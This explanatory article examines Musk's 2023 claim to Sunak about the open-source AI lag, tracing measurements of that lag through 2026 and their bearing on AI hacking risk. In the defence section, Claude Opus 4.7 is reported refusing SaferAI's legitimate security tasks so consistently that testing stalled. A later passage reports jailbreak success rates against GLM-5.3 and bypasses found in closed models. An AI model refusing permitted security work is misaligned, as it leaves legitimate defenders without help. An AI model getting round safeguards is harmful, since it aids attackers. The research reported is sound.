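# Elon Musk's Remark to Rishi Sunak That Open-Source AI Lags Closed Models by Six to Twelve Months

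## What Musk said to Sunak, and what he did not say

On 2 November 2023 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, that open-source AI tends to trail closed AI by six to twelve months. He added that this "might be an OK situation" and that he had a slight bias towards open source. They were speaking on stage in London, hours after the end of the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies that Sunak had convened at Bletchley Park. The remark was one answer in a conversation that also covered jobs, robots and China. It bears on a recurring dispute at the summit over whether companies that build powerful AI models should let anyone download them.

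Musk had a stake in that dispute. He co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015 and later left it. In early 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, and that July he launched xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, according to The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023).

The talk took place at Lancaster House, a government venue in central London, after Sunak had travelled back from Bletchley, according to Henshall's *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (2023). The audience consisted of business chiefs. The talk was not broadcast live, and the video went up afterwards on X, Musk's social network, according to LBC's *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay* (2023). Accounts differ on whether the press could ask questions. Korn's CNN article, *Elon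 Musk sees an AI future where ‘no job is needed’*, says that journalists put questions at the end. But the New Statesman's *Sunak's softball interview with Elon Musk was embarrassing to watch* (2023), a first-hand account from the back rows where the press sat, says that the organisers let no journalist ask a question. The audio supports the second account, since the questioners who give an affiliation come from business, including a founder from Leeds and someone from Adobe.

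### Open, closed and weights

Musk and Sunak both used "open source" loosely. Training an AI model like ChatGPT adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits the training examples. The weights determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and train it further for their own purposes.

The developer of a closed model keeps that file, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best-known case in 2023. Anyone can download the file for an open-weight model and run it. The prominent example at the time was Llama 2, from Facebook's parent company Meta. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the scepticism about open models at Bletchley seemed to be directed almost entirely at Llama 2.

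In the strict sense, an open-source model must be downloadable, and its developer must also release the code and enough about the training data for outsiders to study and rebuild the model, under a licence that allows free use. ITPro's *‘I find it a pretty big turnoff’* reports that experts have doubted that Llama counts as fully open source. Musk went on to describe to Sunak a huge file of numbers that people can possess but not read. This is an open-weight model, which is what "open source" means in their exchange.

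The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which collects the chairs' summaries, describes a first-day roundtable chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Participants acknowledged that open models help transparency and research, but they were particularly concerned that a developer who has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them if the model turns out to be dangerous. They left the balance of risk and benefit for further discussion.

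### The exchange

Sunak raised open source after asking about regulation and about his own decision to invite China. He said there had been a good debate on it that day. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records a debate, in which participants weighed possible safety risks against innovation and transparency. The sides were fairly well known by then. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, leaned towards the closed approach, while Meta, Stability AI and the research group Eleuther leaned towards open source, according to a Politico item reproduced by OpenUK (2023), a British body that promotes open technology.

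Sunak credited Musk with making some of X's algorithms public. He then said that some people feared bad actors would use open-source models, while others called such models critical to innovation. He asked how we should approach this.

Musk began by saying that open-source "algorithms and data" "tend to lag the closed source by 6 to ...", according to the transcript that the American magazine Skeptic published in June 2024. The phrase "algorithms and data" is odd, since people who download a model are not downloading algorithms and data in the ordinary sense. A few sentences later, though, he called a model a "gigantic data file", so by "data" he may well have meant the weights. He named no models and gave no source for the figure, which would have to be checked by measurement.

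He then converted the delay into a difference in ability. If AI improves by a factor of five, he said, a model that is a year behind is five times worse. The factor of five came from his estimate, given to Sunak some minutes earlier, that AI capability was growing at least fivefold and perhaps tenfold a year. If capability multiplies by g each year and open models run L years behind, closed models are g^L times as capable. Musk did the calculation only for a twelve-month delay. With a six-month delay, fivefold growth would make closed models about 2.2 times as capable. Tenfold growth would make them about 3.2 times as capable with a six-month delay and 10 times with a twelve-month delay. He never said what capability is measured in, so "five times worse" illustrates how a delay compounds but cannot be checked as it stands.

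"And that might be an OK situation," Musk went on. He did not say why. Presumably he thought the world could live with freely available models if they were much weaker than the best ones. He immediately qualified this, saying that open-source AI would certainly approach human-level intelligence and perhaps exceed it. "I don't quite know what to do about it," he said. He thought some amount of open source was more or less inevitable. He did not explain what he feared from an open model at that level, whether misuse or loss of control.

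Musk then said he guessed that he leaned slightly towards open source, because with an open model, unlike a closed one, "at least you can see what's going on". But he immediately questioned whether you actually know what is going on even with an open model. A programmer can read ordinary software line by line and work out what each line will do, but a neural network, the kind of system that modern AI models are, is "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers". You can run it and test it, but its behaviour is probabilistic, and nobody can predict it by reading the file.

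Sunak responded only to that last point. He agreed that AI is not like normal software and said this was why governments needed to look at models while developers were still training them. He then turned to jobs, and neither man went back to the lag or to the question of who might misuse open models. Sunak had also asked where governments should aim any regulation or monitoring, but Musk proposed nothing on that in his answer.

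### Who mentioned bad actors

Sunak used the phrase "bad actors" in his question, where he was reporting someone else's fear. Musk did not repeat the phrase in his answer, and he neither endorsed nor dismissed the worry. A summary in which Musk warns Sunak that bad actors will exploit open-source AI therefore attributes Sunak's words to Musk. IoT World Today's *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit*, a report from the same week that quotes much of Musk's answer, attributes no such warning to him.

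Two transcripts cover the passage. Skeptic's is readable but edited, though its editors describe the changes as "only minor edits for clarity". The other is a machine transcript of the full audio that appears with Metacast's *Latest* (2026), a podcast episode that presented the conversation as a new Musk interview about two and a half years after the event. The machine transcript is full of mishearings. It has "magic gene" where Musk said "magic genie", and it gives the lag as "six to twelve", without a unit. The unit is clearly months, since both Skeptic and IoT World Today include it and Musk speaks of being "a year behind" a moment later.

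The transcripts agree on the substance of Musk's answer. Both include every part of it in the same order, including the word "might." Skeptic left out some of the surrounding talk, including a joke in which Musk compared a neural network to a giant file of comma-separated values, a very plain format for a table of numbers.

Elsewhere Skeptic's edits were more than "minor". Musk told Sunak that he had been "somewhat of a Cassandra" about AI, which Henshall also quoted at the time, but Skeptic changed this to "somewhat concerned". Skeptic also moved Sunak's story about putting AI on the government's website from his reply to an audience member into his conversation with Musk. The magazine's version is therefore a good guide to what the two men meant, but not to their exact words.

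Skeptic and the machine transcript word Sunak's question differently. In Skeptic, he says that "some are very concerned" about bad actors. In the machine transcript, he refers to one man, whom he and Musk had discussed "on the way in" and who has "particularly been very concerned". The software rendered the man's name as "every hint and". This is probably "Geoffrey Hinton", which sounds similar and fits the sentence. Hinton is the neural-network pioneer who left Google in 2023 and began to warn publicly about AI. Skeptic gives no name at this point, and a three-minute captioned clip on Dailymotion omits the open-source exchange, so the name remains unconfirmed until someone checks the line against the recording.

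Whoever the man was, it was Sunak, not Musk, who brought up the man's fear. The machine transcript could mislead a quick reader because it splits Sunak's speech between "Speaker 2" and "Speaker 3", with the words "by bad actors" under Speaker 3. Musk is Speaker 4. But Speaker 3 also says he believes that "work gives you meaning", a line that Henshall attributes to the Prime Minister.

### The answer about bots

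Musk gave other warnings that evening. He put the chance of AI turning out badly at about twenty percent, and he wanted humanoid robots to have an off switch that no software update could override. He came closest to warning about the misuse of open models during the audience questions. Skeptic's transcript does not cover those questions, so the machine transcript is the only source for his wording.

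The founder from Leeds said that phishing attacks, in which fraudsters pose as someone trustworthy to get passwords or money, had increased within months of ChatGPT's launch and were using much more sophisticated language. The founder asked how businesses and consumers could come to trust the technology, and Musk replied that they should not trust it all that much. He said that even open-source AI could now pass the tests websites use to tell humans from bots, such as picking out the traffic lights in a picture, and would soon do so better and faster than people. He said that someone running bots could use readily available AI and did not need to be "leading in the field".

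He worried about what this would do to social networks. Swarms of automated accounts could like and repost a message until it looked popular when it was not. He proposed a small charge for using X, perhaps a dollar or a pound a year. One person would hardly notice it, but someone who wanted a million bots would need a million ways to pay and would soon run out of stolen credit cards. (He also put the fee at three cents a day, which comes to about eleven dollars a year, so either he misspoke or the transcription software made an error.) He expected any social network that did not charge to be overrun. Sunak replied that researchers on the government's AI task force had just published work in which they used AI to create fake profiles and infiltrate particular groups on social media.

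Musk himself was worried here about people misusing open-source AI, but his concern was narrow. He was answering a question about phishing and trust, and he spoke of spam and manipulation. He suggested a fee on his own platform but did not suggest limiting the release of weights. His answer is in some tension with his earlier remark that the lag might be acceptable. Although open models by his account still lagged the best closed ones, they were already good enough for anyone who wanted to run a million bots.

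## The lag of six to twelve months, and whether the figure was right

Checking Musk's figure of six to twelve months means measuring the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. This requires a scale for ability, and researchers nearly always use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. It also requires dates, and because outsiders rarely know when a developer finished a model, they use its release date.

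### Looking back and looking forward

The lag at a given score is the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), gives the same lag for R1.

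The lag can be measured backward or forward. Someone looking back in January 2025 would have said that open models had reached the level of closed models from 130 days earlier. Someone who asked in September 2024 when open models would match the new frontier would have had to wait the same 130 days to find out. For any given date, the two lags usually differ. When R1 appeared, OpenAI had already released the full o1, and nobody could yet say how long open models would take to match it. Only the backward lag can be measured at the time, and Musk's phrase "a year behind" fits it better, but anyone preparing for what open models will soon be able to do needs the forward one.

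The lag also depends on the day it is measured. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's count. On 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a shorter average lag than measuring every day.

### How much worse is "five times worse"?

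Musk's "five times worse" assumed fivefold annual growth and a full year's delay. At the same growth rate, a four-month delay, which is nearer to some later measurements, would make open models only about 1.7 times worse. But Musk expected AI's capability to grow faster than that, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying "It'll certainly grow by an order of magnitude next year". On that forecast, a year's delay would make open models ten times worse.

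The factor by which one model outperforms another depends on the measure. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, against OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek solved 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 100 per cent, so GPT-5.5 was barely better (CAISI, 2026). On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent, a factor of 1.8. CAISI also fitted a statistical model from exam research, which gives every AI model an ability and every task a difficulty. By this measure, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times as high as DeepSeek's.

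The length of the tasks a model can complete is a more natural unit. The research organisation METR measures this by estimating how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model gets right half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a fit to METR's data in which this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, with open models about 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Doubling every 5.5 months is about 4.5-fold growth a year, so Musk's "five times worse" for a year's delay was a good guess if ability means task length.

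The gap between open and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on a measure that grows fivefold a year, and open models trail by exactly twelve months. The best open model scores 20, a difference of 80. A year later the scores are 500 and 100, a difference of 400. The lag and the ratio are unchanged, but the closed model can do far more that the open one can't. If growth then sped up to tenfold a year, the ratio would also widen unless the lag shrank to about 8.4 months.

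### The figure in 2023

When Musk spoke, GPT-4 had been on sale since March. The timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists only three by then: Meta's LLaMA in February, Llama 2 in July, and Mistral 7B, from a French start-up, in September.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares models from this period on four benchmarks that mattered then: school mathematics problems, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions. The researchers ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware of the time for the open models. They scaled each benchmark so that the period's best result was 100, then averaged the four scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the model family behind the first ChatGPT, scored 75.7, while the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion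 weights, scored 39.9.

When Musk spoke, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, Meta's best open model had little more than half the score of a model that was no longer OpenAI's best. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, open models did not close that gap until July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. That was almost 20 months after ChatGPT's launch, or nearly 17 months after OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers in March 2023. They tested a small selection of models, and one they left out may have closed the gap a few months sooner, but probably not soon enough to bring the lag under a year.

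The lag behind GPT-4 was similar. In a 2024 study, the research group Epoch AI examined the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of models released since 2018. TIME reported that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4, and that Epoch's lead researcher, Ben Cottier, put the general lag at about one year. The lag ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). In a later analysis, Epoch AI dated the catch-up slightly earlier, to DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, a difference that was not statistically significant.

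The next catch-up was quicker. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and that December DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on the SemiAnalysis composite. The lag of about seven and a half months was within Musk's range. It was shorter partly because GPT-4o was barely more capable than GPT-4. OpenAI had built it to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter, Cloutier and colleagues write, and by December had already moved on to o1.

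Musk's figure was too short as a description of November 2023, because the two most important closed models both kept their lead for more than a year. He said that open source "tends" to lag by six to twelve months, and as a claim about the usual lag, twelve months was roughly right but six was too short. The figure would have been more accurate as a forecast. An open model matched GPT-4 about six months after he spoke if DeepSeek-V2 counts, and less than nine months after if only Llama 3.1 does.

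### What later measurements found

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best models of any kind by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch measured how much later the best open-weight model reached each score than the best model of any kind, and averaged the delays across the scores that both had reached. The best open-weight model also scored an average of 7 points below the best model available at the same time, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

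Epoch's three-month average is hard to reconcile with the 14 months that open models took to match GPT-4. This is probably partly because Epoch averaged the lag over scores rather than days. GPT-4's lead lasted many months but covered only a few points on the scale, so it had little effect on the average. The lag also disappeared at times. On the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

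Epoch repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 with a different method. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. It found an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points (90 per cent interval 7 to 11), roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch describes this as slightly larger than its 2025 result. Since the 2025 figure averages over scores and the 2026 figure over days, the extra month is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

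A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks separated public tests, whose questions anyone can look up, from private ones. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open model passing the same one, with thresholds usually set at every five percentage points. The current lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

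Raschka's figures, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, run up to December 2026 and are mostly shorter. At launch, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. On 3 December the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and was about three months behind. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate, that closed models lead by less than a year.

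Researchers also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open developers match each new kind of model in half the time the previous kind took. Matching the first reasoning model took 8.5 months, and matching Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own), took 4.8. But GPT-5.2, from the same period as Opus 4.5, took six months to match, and three periods are little evidence for a trend. In the 17-benchmark comparison, by contrast, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

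Even if the lag in months has really shrunk, open models might not be closer in ability. According to SemiAnalysis, leading closed models came out every 213 days on average in the GPT-4 period and every 51 days in the agent period. At those rates, a four-month lag now spans more than two releases, whereas a fourteen-month lag used to span about two.

### Why the measurements disagree

The spread in estimates of the lag is easiest to see when several people measure the same model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the programmer yaroslavvb took each open-weight model that outscored all earlier ones on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and looked up when a closed model had first scored as high. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers one of those models, made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

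| Open-weight model | Measured by | Level with | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Epoch AI, 2025 index | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Epoch AI's 2024 study, in TIME | First GPT-4 | About 16 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
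| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

One cause is tuning to public benchmarks. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test, or fail to keep the test's questions out of the training data, and the model's score then rises more than its ability. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months old. On most of CAISI's public science and mathematics tests, V4 Pro matched or narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44 per cent to Opus's 60, and on a private set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 it scored 46 to Opus's 63.

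Poor hosting can also make an open model look worse than it is, because testers often rent it from an outside company that may run it badly. Poor hosting does not explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the weights on cloud machines it had set up itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for errors. It also chose its tests in advance, which matters because an American agency comparing American and Chinese models has a stake in the answer. Still, tuning may not account for the whole difference. These models all score above 90 per cent on several of the public mathematics tests, so those tests cannot show a gap even if nobody has trained for them.

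The choice of tests also matters because models do better on some tests than on others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber abilities, but four months on the general index. Old models are especially hard to rank. yaroslavvb finds the widest lag, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, only weeks before the lag is narrowest in the 17-benchmark comparison. The index behind the 9.8-month figure uses tests hard enough for the models of 2026, so older models score low and, as yaroslavvb warns, their order is noisy.

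The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recomputes its index many times from random samples of its benchmark results, and treats an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those runs, which is a lenient standard. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, its estimate would rise from four months to six, the bottom of Musk's range, so I would not read much into that difference. The difference between public and private tests matters more. Private tests are probably the better guide to ability, and if they are, Musk's six to twelve months describes 2026 better than it described 2023.

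All these figures leave out closed models that nobody outside the developer can use. Raschka and Epoch both warn that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier in private. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so counting from then would add seven months to the 14 that DeepSeek-V2 took to match it. Open developers also take time to publish a model after training it, so the lag would grow by less than seven months if both models were timed from the end of training. But anyone who wanted to download the weights of a model that capable had to wait the full 21 months after one first existed.

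## Whether a delay makes open models acceptable

Musk told Sunak that a lag "might be an OK situation" but did not explain why. The following argument would support that view, though he may have had other reasons.

1. Dangerous abilities appear in closed models before they appear in open-weight ones.
2. The time in between, the preparation window, is long enough for defenders to get ready.
3. Defenders use it.
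4. The open-weight models that arrive afterwards do a tolerable amount of harm.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner made a similar case in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, and called the delay an "adaptation buffer". Hacking is the best test of the argument so far, because a closed model reached an alarming level of skill in April 2026 and an open-weight model came close within five months.

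### Do closed models get there first?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which Sunak's government set up to test AI models, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that closed models have led open ones throughout. The model that caused the alarm in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was also closed. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, from start to finish on its own.

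But dangerous abilities need not arrive in that order, because an open developer can train for one skill in particular. Z.ai had its open-weight model GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4 to Mythos 5's 78.0. These are Z.ai's own figures, as given in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and developers' scores on public tests tend to overstate their models' abilities. Still, they suggest that open models can almost catch up in one part of hacking while remaining far behind in another.

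Toner points out that a new technique could also make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The delay would then give defenders no time to prepare.

### How long is the window?

AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background, and the hardest suited experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

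AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. An attack on one of these takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. So AISI's headline lag of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may get stuck in one because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

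For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, within Musk's range. The lag has therefore shrunk, at least for the best open model. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, likewise judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which puts the lag at four months.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a longer lag, six to seven months, for the newer GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that covers only cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

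The two estimates are closer than they look. AISI counted from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks. If Epoch had counted back from their release in late August, the same scores would give a lag of four to six months.

An open model's lag in general ability is a poor guide to its lag in hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general index when it came out, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes it as far behind the leading American models on cyber tests.

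Whether four to seven months is enough depends on what defenders have to do. If the work takes longer than the lag, open-weight models with the dangerous ability will be available before it is finished. Suppose a hospital group needs a year to replace its old software. A twelve-month lag, the top of Musk's range, would cover the whole job. A six-month lag would leave the hospitals exposed for six months, and a four-month lag for eight. An urgent fix to a web browser might take only days, so any of these lags would be long enough.

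### What happened after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Adding each lag to that date shows when an open-weight model of the same ability should have appeared.

| Lag | Expected open-weight match |
|---|---|
| AISI, 2026 models: 4 to 7 months | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| AISI, 2025 models: 6 to 10 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |
| Epoch AI: 6 to 7 months | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |
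| Musk: 6 to 12 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 April 2027 |

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after the announcement. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano and colleagues concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

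Other tests show a clearer gap. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cyber index, five points more than GLM-5.3, which was still the top open-weight model on the index in late October. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

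An open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview by late August, but none had fully matched it on Epoch's index by late October. The August date probably matters more to defenders, since an attacker can do a lot with a model that succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts instead of 14. Anyone who had relied on the six-month end of Musk's range would have expected such a model in October, almost six weeks too late.

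### Do defenders use the time?

Anthropic tried to make sure that defenders used the delay. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Sunak, who had asked Musk about open source in 2023, defended this approach in May 2026 in "AI's Mythos Moment", an episode of *Tools and Weapons*, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said defenders needed time to get ahead before a model like this came out, because otherwise "we're giving the bad guys a head start". This is close to the reasoning that Musk left out of his answer. Sunak advises both Anthropic and Microsoft, and he acknowledged that he would be expected to take Anthropic's side. He also conceded that nobody had settled which models should be restricted or who should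 decide who gets access.

A developer can restrict its own model for as long as it likes, but this only delays wider access until someone else publishes an equivalent. Anthropic's partners had less than five months before GLM-5.3. Z.ai also held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it.

Finding a flaw protects no one until a developer fixes it and users install the fix. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that attackers can use AI to turn published security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update.

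The delay also helps some defenders more than others. Sunak said that as prime minister he had been fairly confident in the biggest banks, which had large budgets and IT departments. He worried more about utilities and smaller financial firms, which are not used to paying for advanced defences. These organisations are also the least likely to be among a developer's chosen partners. The assumption that defenders use the delay to prepare is therefore true of some large companies and security specialists, but doubtful for many of the organisations that most need to prepare.

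### Is what follows tolerable?

Musk raised the main objection to relying on a delay when he told Sunak that open-source AI would certainly approach human-level intelligence and might exceed it. If open models trail closed models by a constant lag, they eventually reach every level that closed models reach, so the lag would only postpone an open model of human-level ability.

Musk's "five times worse" compares open models with the closed models of the same day, which can obscure how dangerous an open model is in itself. Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, which keeps moving, and policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. A model that can do that is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. Toner accepts that the better model may help defenders to some extent in some cases. This is more plausible for software,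 where a defender can use a stronger model to find a flaw first, than for a disease that is already spreading.

A weaker model can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek didn't get as far, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus.

A developer cannot take back weights once people have downloaded them. The company behind a closed model can monitor what customers do, block requests, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that these safeguards all require control over access. Training a model to refuse harmful requests builds some protection into the weights, but people who have the weights can often remove it easily.

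Some recent open models had few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells a rival product, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, which is made by Musk's company xAI. Google and xAI can fix those weaknesses for every user, while Z.ai cannot fix copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines.

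A developer that has waited longer than necessary can still publish the weights, but it can't take them back if it publishes too soon. This is a reason to wait when nobody knows whether defenders are ready.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert had pointed out that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed in October. Lambert largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive overhaul of how the industry handles software.

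The calm after GLM-5.3's release is evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if a similar open model had been released in April, because by late August defenders had been using Mythos Preview to look for flaws for months. If that head start worked, one would expect a quiet September. Most of the October news concerned flaws that people had found and were fixing, so it does not show how much damage open models did.

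### Open models as a defence

Some people argue that open models are useful for defense and not mainly a threat that others must prepare for. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Z.ai argues that smaller security teams and developers of open-source software should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few closed developers, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

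Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, so giving both the same model helps the gang first. He thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly at all.

Papadatos is probably right about speed, but his own organisation's tests partly support Delangue. Claude Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its benchmark. A small security team doing legitimate work could run into the same refusals. Vetted access to closed models would solve this without publishing weights, provided that developers extend it beyond large organisations. Where they don't, an open model may be the only capable tool a small team can get.

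### Leaving out dangerous training material

Developers could also publish less dangerous models by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Kimi K3 is slight evidence that this could work. The Decoder suggests that it may be weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. American officials have accused the company of training on Claude's answers without permission.

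But the method depends on every leading open developer choosing to use it. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. Someone with the weights and suitable material could also put back part of what a developer had left out.

### Adapting during the delay

Toner accepts that dangerous models will spread and asks what society should do before they do. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep such models away from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. Toner thinks this would fail because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so fast. She says that what once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer hardware take a year or less to match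 the frontier. Enforcing a ban would mean watching ever more people and machines, with less and less success.

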